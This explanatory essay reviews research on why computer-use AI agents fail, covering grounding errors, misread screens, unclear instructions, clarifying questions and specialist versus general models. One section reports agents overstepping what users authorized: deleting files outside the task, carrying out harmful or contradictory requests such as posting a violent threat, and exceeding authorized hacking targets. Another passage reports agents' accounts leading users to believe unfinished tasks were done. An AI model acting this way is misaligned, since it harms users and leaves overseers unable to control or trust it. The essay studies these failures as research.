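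The share of some errors also varies between models, though not in every audit. Among the 2,250 points at which Hu and colleagues had agents take over after an error, execution errors accounted for 9.7% for the three strongest models and 20.1% for the three weaker ones. Runs that continued for longer after the error contribute more points, so these percentages aren't exactly shares of failures. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share of grounding errors for GPT-5 (24.6%) and across all five models tested (22.6%).

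Kodandaram and colleagues studied requests from eight blind people who used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. The study's category of grounding errors includes cases where the agent invented a control or looked for one in the wrong place, so these errors could occur even though the agent received a structured list of the controls as well as a screenshot. For example, when asked to protect a Word document with a password, the agent looked for the command under the Home tab instead of the Review tab. That error comes from not knowing the program or from planning badly, rather than from clicking inaccurately. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes another set of agents, uses separate codes for clicks that miss their target and for targets that aren't on the screen.

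The word "grounding" can mislead even more than this. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents on requests that draw on the user's first-person view, and its "context grounding" includes working out which item on a website the user means. Errors of this kind account for 90.2% of failures in one of its three settings. A reader who thought these were clicking errors would see overwhelming support for the narrow explanation, but many of these agents may have clicked exactly where they intended.

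Counting several causes per run also raises every share. Choi and colleagues' four categories add up to about 250% on OSWorld, an average of about 2.5 causes per failed run. Sun and colleagues tagged 86% of their failed runs with reasoning or planning errors, but those runs could also have had other errors. The upper-limit formula still works with such shares, but the limit becomes very loose because removing one cause leaves the others in place.

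Choi and colleagues gave the OSWorld agent a memory of small image crops from earlier successful actions, along with examples of how to recover from errors. The share of failures that involved misreading the screen fell from 73.1% to 32.3%, but the agent's success rate rose only from 18.3% to 27.2%. Many runs in which the agent no longer misread the screen must have failed anyway. A memory of full screenshots raised success only to 20.4% and made grounding errors more common, perhaps because the extra images distracted the model.

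Misreading is also the most serious gap in Dong and colleagues' categories. None of them covers it, so a misread arrival time could be counted as a planning or checking failure. *CUADebug* (2026), another system for diagnosing failures, separates misunderstanding what is on the screen from clicking in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues also treat perception separately, and it was their largest category, at 36.1% of failures. Perception and execution together account for about 55%, which would raise the upper limit to 22 points for an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks. Misreadings also caused most of the lost points in the office tasks that Artificial Analysis ran with much newer models.

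These figures support the narrow explanation much more strongly than the 5.6 points do. But agents can make perception errors even when they are able to read the screen. When Hu and colleagues told agents only that they had made some mistake, the agents recovered in 15 more runs, 13 of which involved perception errors. The agents could evidently read the details correctly but hadn't looked again until they were told of a mistake.

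### Where agents fail

An audit can also record where in a program agents fail. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) grouped screens by function, so that two shops' purchase pages would count as the same state, and tracked eight open models on three phone apps and three websites. On average, 60.4% of failures occurred in 20% of the states.

Failures cluster in a few trouble spots that developers could try to fix, though some of the clustering is due to traffic. In the three apps and sites where the researchers measured traffic, the busiest quarter of states accounted for about 52% of all steps, so many failures would occur there even if every screen were equally hard. Extra guidance at the trouble spots raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 points, or 1.9 when the researchers tested it on runs they hadn't used to find those spots. Guidance on every screen lowered the share by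 3.2 points. The trouble spots are real, but this kind of guidance does little to fix them.

### Click by click with newer models

Many of these runs used models that are now old. Dong and colleagues took their web runs from a 2025 collection, and the models in *GUITAR* are older open ones such as Qwen2.5-VL. Pointing has improved a lot since then, so aiming errors probably cause a smaller share of failures in the best current agents.

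Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers more recent models. It has 305 desktop tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. People spent over 5,000 hours labelling the steps of sample runs. Their 67,264 labels record which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. An AI judge, which agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was completed in 94.1% of cases, then assessed the models in the table below.

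The results show how often each kind of action makes progress towards a subgoal. That depends on both choosing a useful action and aiming it well, so the results don't divide failures by cause.

| Model | Clicks that make progress | Drags and pointer moves that make progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 76.7% |
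| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 57.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

Inaccurate clicking still limits some models. MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example by clicking beside the X when it tried to close a window. Wang and colleagues found that the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely made such mistakes.

Among models that click well, clicking skill explains little of the difference in how many tasks they complete. Opus 4.8 was much better than Opus 4.7 at clicking and especially at dragging, but its completion rate was only one percentage point higher. Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks made progress almost as often as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that gives up early may never reach the subgoals with the hardest clicks.

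Even a successful run can contain long stretches of useless actions. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

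## Tests of whether agents do what the user meant

Most benchmarks give the agent complete instructions, so they measure how well it carries out a request rather than how well it understands one. Real requests leave things out. In the train errand, the user expects the agent to obey the stated conditions, fill in obvious details such as their usual station, ask about anything important that it can't work out, and buy nothing but the ticket. Researchers have tested agents on all four, though often with typed commands or page text instead of a screen.

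### Obeying the conditions the user gave

An agent that books a cheap refundable ticket for Friday on a train arriving at 10:40 has still failed if the user asked to arrive earlier. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim et al., 2026) tests agents on similar errands using BookingArena, a set of 120 booking tasks on 20 real travel sites. The easy tasks have about four conditions each and the hard ones about seven. An AI judge looks at the last page the agent reached and checks each condition separately.

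The March 2025 version of OpenAI's Operator met 68.7% of the conditions but completed only 33.0% of the tasks. If its misses had been independent, it would have completed only about 14%, so they must have clustered in certain runs. It completed 83.3% of the tasks on Orbitz and none on Booking.com, Radisson or Megabus. That looks more like trouble with particular sites than a general tendency to drop the user's conditions, which fits the narrow explanation. But each site had only six tasks, and this version of Operator is old.

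Agents also forget requirements. In Kodandaram and colleagues' study of blind people's requests, agents got only partway in 2,148 attempts, and in 481 of these (22.4%) they had lost a requirement. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, for example, agents sometimes changed only the font. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports similar lapses with file formats and naming rules. A harness could prevent some of these lapses by listing the requirements at the start and making the agent check each one before it finishes.

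Newer models also have trouble with conditions when people express them in ordinary language. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 74 web tasks to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An AI model played 44 users, from specialists to retirees. It rewrote each instruction in the user's own words and answered the agent's questions. On average, agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

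In 1,230 runs, a model scored lower than it had with the original instruction, but only 17.1% of these runs lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had mentioned and still got at least one requirement wrong. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, because the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first. In one case, a simulated retiree wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it, and the user rated the run five out of five, but the grader failed it because no offer had been sent.

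Misplaced clicks can't explain the 59.9%, because the agents read the pages as text and chose controls from a list. But this category includes both requests the agents misunderstood and requests they understood but carried out badly. Each model also tried each version of a task only once, so some of the lower scores must be bad luck. The experiment shows that wording matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the agents misunderstood the users.

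### Filling in what the user left out

The train request doesn't specify the departure station or which card to use. An assistant who had booked for the user before would know, and an agent could find out from old tickets in the user's email. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a desktop filled with the records of Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, including 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders. The 184 tasks resemble requests that people had shared in an online community for a personal agent. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of six models, met every criterion on 55.4% of the tasks.

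Eleven of the tasks require the agent to infer a habit that Michael never wrote down, such as how much he usually tips on food deliveries. Opus solved 82% of these and 54% of the tasks that asked for a single recorded fact. GPT-5.5 solved 45% of the habit tasks. With so few tasks the exact figures mean little, but the best model could evidently infer habits.

Jang and colleagues also sorted 884 explanations of failed criteria across the six models. In 677, the agent had stopped too early or skipped an app that it needed, and in only 31 had it invented personal information. This counts against the idea that guessing people's preferences is the main obstacle, at least when the answer is somewhere on the computer. But an agent asked about tips knows which habit to look for, while an agent booking a train has to think of checking the old tickets without being prompted.

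Websites can also hide choices that matter. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who orders a fish burger meal and wants a medium Coke Zero without ice. The app makes the agent choose a drink, but it sets the ice by default and puts the option in a menu that the agent may never open. A rail site might also preselect a seat or a paper ticket. The agent could then finish the purchase without noticing that it had a choice.

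### Asking the user

An agent may not be able to find out from the computer whether the user would accept a refund as a voucher, so it should ask. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built *AppWorld-UL*, a set of 516 tasks that require the agent to consult the user in this way. They started with fully specified tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify, then removed a necessary fact, made the goal impossible, or made the action consequential enough that the agent should get approval. For example, a user who bought several shirts last week might ask the agent to return "the shirt I bought last week". An AI model plays the user and reveals the missing facts only when the agent asks a relevant question.

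Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 41.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it was given all the answers in advance and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. The 41.8% is a slightly stricter score, because it also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. These agents called APIs and never saw a screen, so the gap between 41.8% and 78.1% comes almost entirely from the conversation with the user. In failed runs, agents asked only 37–40% of the questions they needed to. Some didn't notice the problem, some noticed it and made up the missing fact, and others got an answer but then forgot part of the original request.

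In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set tasks for pairs of anonymous agents and chose the better one. One common fault was asking too few clarifying questions, and people preferred agents that asked well-judged ones. Most of the models tested were from 2025. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome, but gives no score for this.

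Making an agent ask more questions didn't improve its score. When Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rewritten requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine models had asked in the main experiment were about something the user had left out.

Developers can train models to ask better questions, though. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask for clarification, which it did for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. On programming tasks, a specially trained model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Neither model was operating websites, but the results suggest that asking for clarification is partly a separable skill,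 as the narrow explanation predicts.

Some gaps in a user's instructions are much harder to notice than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks that agents do with software tools and made either the goal, the background information or the constraints vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and got no reply. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. They estimate that answering the agents' questions would have allowed some of the unfinished tasks to be completed but would not have prevented most of the violations.

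This makes sense because an agent tends to ask when it gets stuck, and a missing prohibition doesn't stop it from continuing. It can't book a train without a destination, so it will probably ask for one. But if a user who walks slowly hasn't ruled out short connections, the agent can book a journey with a four-minute connection without asking.

### Staying within what the user authorized

A request for a train ticket doesn't authorize the agent to buy travel insurance too, even if insurance seems wise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes "action overreach", such as phoning the airport unasked, from "data overreach", such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

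*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents that write software can infer the limits of harmless requests. In one scenario, three of four products deleted an old settings file that was outside the task. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarizes the study, one of the products, Claude Code, overstepped in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. So it was worse at inferring a boundary than at obeying a written one. The 17.1% is probably more relevant to ordinary use, because users seldom list everything an agent mustn't do, although these agents weren't using websites.

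Agents may also pursue a goal when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calls this "blind goal-directedness" and tests it with 90 desktop tasks.

| Kind of task | Example | Runs in which agents pursued the goal blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Posting the text of a file as a comment, when the text is a violent threat | 81.1% |
| Ambiguous | Running "a script" that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes everything | 74.0% |
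| Contradictory or impossible | Protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% |

The average over nine models was 80.8%. Agents fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3% of runs, and in many of the others they tried and failed. Telling them to consider safety and context, or to reflect before acting, reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

These rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also more than a year old. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can operate a computer competently without considering whether it should carry out a task. The smallest models did less damage only because they were bad at carrying out their plans.

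A fairly simple addition may fix part of this. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes agents that were good at ordinary interface tasks but kept going when instructions contradicted themselves or the screen. The researchers added a step in which the agent checks whether the request is feasible, and a mechanism that steers it towards stopping if not. Five agents then handled conflicting requests significantly better and did no worse on normal tasks. This favours the narrow explanation, though a contradiction is easier to detect than a purchase the user would regret.

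The newest models also overstep less. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, a model that stays within its authorized target when hacking might still do other things the user didn't want, such as buying insurance.

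Another OpenAI test, closer to web errands, uses computer-use tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of them, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 9.5% and 18.3% for three Claude models. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's actions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 4.3%, a reduction of about four fifths without any change to the model. This also favours the narrow explanation, although the reviewer itself needs some ability to judge what a user would accept.

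### Does intent make the problem general?

Defenders of the general explanation can argue that the difficulty remains even if an agent clicks perfectly. To guess whether the user would want the cheap train that arrives at 5:20 a.m., the agent has to know that people need sleep, that someone who must arrive before 10 probably has an appointment then, and that most people wouldn't wait at a station for over four hours to save $3 but might to save $80. Other errands depend on other facts about people, and the list of such facts has no obvious end.

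People also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a request can therefore be ill-posed even for an assistant that could carry out every reading of it. Researchers face the same problem when they grade agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its AI grader to consider what "a reasonable user" would expect, because a fixed list of forbidden actions wouldn't cover every case. If any ordinary errand can depend on any fact about human life, even buying a ticket requires broad understanding.

 

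An errand could depend on any fact, but most depend on only a few. For a ticket purchase, these are usually facts such as the user's station, budget and working hours, and a language model already has general knowledge about sleep and appointments. This doesn't settle whether the task is AI-complete, since a model with that knowledge is already a fairly general system. But it does mean that agents' current mistakes often come from failing to use knowledge they already have.

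A defender of the narrow explanation can add that developers could store the user's preferences, though existing systems don't always do so. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), two memory systems for web agents recorded how to browse a blog but not which topics the user liked. That seems easy to fix. It is more worrying that GPT-6 Astra did no better overall when Li, Cao and colleagues showed it the user's profile. Its score fell by 2.7 points on tasks that involved finding information and rose by 2.8 on those that involved taking action, and the rise could be due to chance. However, the profiles covered general traits such as age, income and technical skill, which are less useful for booking a train than a note of the user's usual station.

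Websites can also require confirmation, as OpenAI advises agent developers to do before risky steps. Users can recognise a bad ticket much more easily than they can describe a good one in advance. *Affora* (2026), a study of how to design interfaces for agents, found that extra confirmation steps lengthened the agents' work, but it didn't measure whether they made the work safer. The value of these steps depends on what the user sees. Li, Cao and colleagues looked at 205 failed action tasks in which the agent hadn't stopped at the user's request. Based on the agent's report, simulated users believed that 46% of these tasks were done. After seeing what had changed on the site, they still believed that 27% were done. A confirmation page should therefore show the site's own record of the order, though some users will still approve a mistake.

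Finally, a person with the same vague instructions would often fail too. Nobody can book "the usual train" for a stranger without asking which one. This greatly weakens the evidence from the 73-point fall in *AM-Bench*, because the grader still enforced constraints the agents could no longer read. It also explains why GPT-5.5 completed only 12.8% of tasks in *AppWorld-UL* when the user refused to answer. It doesn't explain the 41.8%, because in those runs the user would have supplied the missing facts if the agent had asked. A competent human assistant would presumably have asked more often, but researchers would have to give people the same tasks to learn how much more.

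## Comparisons across models and people

If using websites takes general intelligence, the models that are best at mathematics and law should also be best at using websites, and a small model trained mainly on interfaces should fall behind on complete tasks. Results since 2025 only partly fit this prediction. Some of the best reasoning models of 2025 were bad at using a screen, and in 2026 a few small specialist models caught up with much larger general ones.

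### Specialists on short tasks

H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B is a specialist model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3 billion at a time. In the official OSWorld-Verified results, which Yutori reproduces, it averaged 80.4% over two runs in April 2026. No general-purpose model in the same category had scored above 73.1% by then. In August it was still fourth in that category, behind Claude Fable 5 (86.0%), Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (80.7%). H Company's own *Holo3* (2026) reports a score of 77.8%, slightly below the official average.

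This doesn't necessarily contradict the general explanation, because a specialized model may still have broad abilities. XLANG Lab defines a specialized model as one trained specifically to be a computer-use agent, whose developers don't emphasize its other abilities. According to the model card for *Holo3*, H Company built it from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model. Holo3 therefore had a broad command of language before its specialized training, probably including the meaning of "refundable ticket".

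### How developers train a specialist

Training usually starts with imitation. A person or another agent completes a task, and the developers record each screenshot and the action that followed it. The model learns to predict the action from the instruction and the screenshot. If a recording shows someone opening the fare conditions before choosing a ticket, the model learns to do the same on similar pages.

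Imitation works well for short tasks, but *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that it often leaves agents unable to cope with errors that build up over a long task. One likely reason is that people make few mistakes in good recordings, so a model that learns from them gets little practice at recovering from errors such as picking the wrong date.

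Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a checker scores the results. In a common method, the model tries the same task several times, and training favours the actions from attempts that scored above average. Suppose it tries to buy a ticket eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat its actions from the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and less likely to repeat those from the six failures, which are 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

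This requires a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded, and a rail company won't let an agent buy thousands of practice tickets. So developers build imitation websites. *CUA-Gym* provides 32,122 training tasks with automatic checks across 16 desktop applications and 94 mock web applications. Two models trained on them scored 62.1% and 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. H Company has coding agents write whole business websites from a specification, along with tasks and scripts that verify the results.

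Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) describes a partly automated training loop. Agents explore each program to find possible tasks, then attempt them to expose faulty checks, such as one that passes a wrong result. Once the model can solve a task reliably, Yutori moves that task from reinforcement learning to the imitation stage and replaces it with a harder one. The company generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications this way in two months.

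### Specialists on long tasks

A high score on two-minute tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on longer ones. The table compares OSWorld-Verified scores with partial scores on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The long-task scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), dated 3 September, and are for runs of up to 500 steps.

| Model | Kind | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
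|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| Navigator n2 (27B) | Specialist | 85.3% | 65.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | General | 80.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 78.7% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | General | 75.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 73.3% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 73.1% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The last four models score within about three points of each other on short tasks, but Sonnet 4.6 scores almost twice as high as the other three on long ones. Holo3's 80.4% on short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle an expense claim.

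Navigator n2 does well on both. It has 27 billion parameters and scored less than a point below Claude Fable 5 on the long tasks, at $1.46 per task. Newer general models have since scored higher, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, though some of that lead may come from corrections to the benchmark. The scores also include partial credit, so two models with the same score can finish very different numbers of tasks.

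n2's advantage over GPT-5.5 appears at the higher step limit. With 150 steps, n2 scored 45.5%, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 46.7%. With 500 steps, n2 reached 65.2%, while GPT-5.5 gained less than three points. So n2 makes much better use of the later steps, though it isn't faster early in a task. Yutori says it trained n2 to plan over long tasks, choose between the screen and code, and condense its record of what it has done. According to the general explanation, agents lack the ability to plan and keep track of a task, but here a developer improved both abilities by training a fairly small model on computer tasks.

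However, n2 specializes in computer use as a whole, which includes writing code and running shell commands when they are quicker, so its success doesn't show that a few mouse skills are enough. The comparison also comes from Yutori, which sells n2, and it combines the company's own measurements with figures from other companies.

### Specialists on unfamiliar software

If the narrow explanation is right, specialists should also succeed on sites they have never seen. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) reports that an earlier browser model, Navigator n1.5, completed 97.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. People graded the runs, and outside researchers verified the result. The next-best model on the official leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, scored 69.0%, but it was older. On Yutori's own Navi-Bench v2, which compares n1.5 with stronger models, its lead is smaller. It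 scored 88.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.0%.

These results come from tasks closer to routine web use than anything on OSWorld. A score of 97.3% on ordinary errands would be hard to explain if each errand needed human-level intelligence. But the model may already be familiar with the sites in a well-known benchmark, since its developers have had years to study them. An agent can also practise on a popular shop's site in a way that it can't on one company's private purchasing system.

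H Company says its Holo3 model "handles known interfaces well" and describes learning new, custom business software as the next step. For Holo4, the successor, it recommends starting with a 35-billion-parameter version that, judging by its name, uses 3 billion parameters at a time. For complex tasks and "novel environments", it recommends a 27-billion-parameter version whose name indicates no such limit. If that version uses all its parameters at once, the advice implies that new software takes more capacity than familiar software. This is only a vendor's recommendation, but it is consistent with the general explanation, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

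### Strong reasoners that were bad at screens

The opposite profile was easy to find in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was one of the best models of its time at mathematics and programming, yet it completed only 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in July. OpenAI's specialist model, *computer-use-preview*, scored 30.5% under the same step limit. In September, DeepMiner-Mano-7B, a specialist with 7 billion parameters, scored 40.1%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model about ten times as large, scored 5.0%.

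Mano and o3 come close to a double dissociation, in which each of two models clearly beats the other at one kind of task. Mano's 17-point lead is far too large to be due to chance on a test of this size, and o3 would almost certainly beat Mano by a wider margin at competition mathematics.

But when Jedi-7B, a small model that finds targets on the screen, did the clicking for o3, o3 completed 51.0% of the tasks, well above Mano's score. The comparison of Mano and o3 is therefore good evidence that pointing is separable, but not that the rest of the task is.

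Navigator n2 and GPT-5.5 make a better test, because GPT-5.5 points accurately, so poor aim can't explain the gaps between them. In Yutori's table, n2 leads on all five benchmarks, by between 6.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 37.5 on MyPCBench, the test built around one man's personal records. The table has no scores for subjects like law or mathematics, so it doesn't show how n2 performs outside computer work. GPT-5.5 would probably score higher there, which would complete the dissociation between computer use and other abilities. But n2 is newer, and small models have improved so much that a 27-billion-parameter model of 2026 may be more generally capable than the largest models of a few years earlier.

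GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7, another general model, at visual precision, but *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Opus did better on tasks where the agent must ask the user something, by 52.0% to 43.1%. Only six tasks require asking, so Opus's lead could be luck. If it is real, it suggests that "using a computer" covers several abilities that don't improve together.

Strong models that are very bad at operating screens have become rare. Some lacked the ability only because their developers hadn't added it yet. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) reports that Tencent added both abilities to its flagship model in November 2026. A model that can't take in images will fail every task that depends on a screenshot, however well it reasons, so that failure doesn't reflect its intelligence. The leading American models now do well at both mathematics and interfaces.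 The general explanation predicts this, but it would also happen if every company trained its models separately for each ability customers want.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

A model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a quite different one fairly well. Epoch AI compared the rankings of many models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

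More than a century ago, psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 language models as if they were people taking 14 tests and also found strong positive correlations between test scores. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology originally referred to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do.

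Researchers use principal component analysis to see how much a single factor explains. The method finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

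OSWorld isn't among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in that component, which include tests of science, programming and mathematics. It is prominent in the second component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
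| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than its general ability would suggest. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 was at the low end.

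This is weak evidence that using a computer is partly separate from general capability. The second component was only borderline significant, and five of its extreme cases came from one company. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores by averaging those of similar models, which probably makes the models look more uniform than they are. The data are from late 2025 and predate the models that now do well at both kinds of task.

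The large first component is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce it. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

Scores in mathematics and on web tasks could correlate strongly across models even if neither ability helped the other, because both improve over time. Suppose the typical score on each rises steadily by 30 points over three years because of unrelated work by different teams. Individual models deviate from each trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at web tasks. If companies release models evenly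 over the three years, the trend contributes a variance of 30²/12 = 75 to each score and the deviations contribute 5² = 25. The correlation between the two scores is then 75/(75 + 25) = 0.75, slightly more than Epoch AI's median.

Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove most of this effect, but few models come out in any one month. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat better evidence. Yutori's 10,000 practice tasks are an example of that spending, and there would be less reason to build them if general ability were enough to use software.

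### Time horizons

Another comparison uses task length. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores to estimate time horizons on nine benchmarks.

METR assumes that the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time task length doubles. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, it takes this factor from its software tests, where it is about e^0.6, or 1.8. A model with a horizon of 2 minutes would then have 1.8 to 1 odds of failing a 4-minute task, so it would succeed about 35% of the time. On 64-minute tasks, five doublings beyond its horizon, it would succeed about 5% of the time.

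In data up to March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two. Computer use was about two years behind, though its horizons were growing at a similar rate.

METR suggests that poor tools could explain part of the lag, and cites OSWorld's observation that 75% of the failures examined were due to inaccurate mouse clicks. That fits the narrow explanation well, but WebArena agents had similarly short horizons even though they received a text description of the page and didn't need to aim clicks.

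METR hasn't updated the comparison between domains, but its method can be used to roughly estimate progress since then. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took the median time of 96 minutes, Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% binary completion would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. Its 83.4% on the original OSWorld, where tasks take about two minutes, would imply 13 minutes, so the two estimates are reasonably close. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% on a corrected version of OSWorld 2.0 would imply about 65 minutes.

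Software horizons have also grown. According to a note added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about 15 times the 65 minutes. The gap is therefore probably still large, though part of it may come from OSWorld 2.0's strict grading, which counts one missed checkpoint as failure.

A steady lag between coding and web tasks fits two explanations. Web tasks might depend on general ability that models acquire only after they can program well. Or companies might have started serious work on interfaces two years later than on code, because text and code were available in huge quantities, unlike recordings of people using software.

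### Does interface training carry over?

Training on one program should do little for others if skill with interfaces is a set of separate habits, but if the skill draws on something general, training should help with unseen programs and perhaps with work that involves no interface.

Small models have had mixed results. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on OSWorld tasks, with text descriptions of the screen as input. The model's scores on the training tasks rose steadily, but its accuracy on tasks held back for testing hardly changed. It had learned the training tasks without getting better at using a computer, though the researchers also think the tasks may have been too hard for a model of this size.

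*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) had more success with an agent trained to navigate simulated interfaces. The simulation involved no typing, scrolling or waiting, yet on real interfaces the agent was 92.25% accurate on typing actions and had some success with the other two. These results are for single actions rather than finished tasks. The underlying model may also have been able to type already, in which case training in the simulation added little to that ability.

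*RecreationWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, tested whether the benefits extend beyond interfaces. In its tasks, an agent has to build a copy of a working application without seeing the code. It must operate the original to find out how it behaves, write a program, run it and compare the two. The researchers collected 35,000 good runs by a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, and trained two other models to imitate them. Both models improved on all five of the other benchmarks tested, three of coding and two of computer use, by up to 17.9 percentage points. They also checked their own output more often, which many failed web agents don't do.

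So training of this kind can transfer quite widely. But the experiment can't show whether practice with interfaces improved the coding, because every training run included both. Some of the gain may come from imitating a larger model, which would help with many things. The researchers also measured progress from the first checkpoint they tested, and ran each task only once at each checkpoint.

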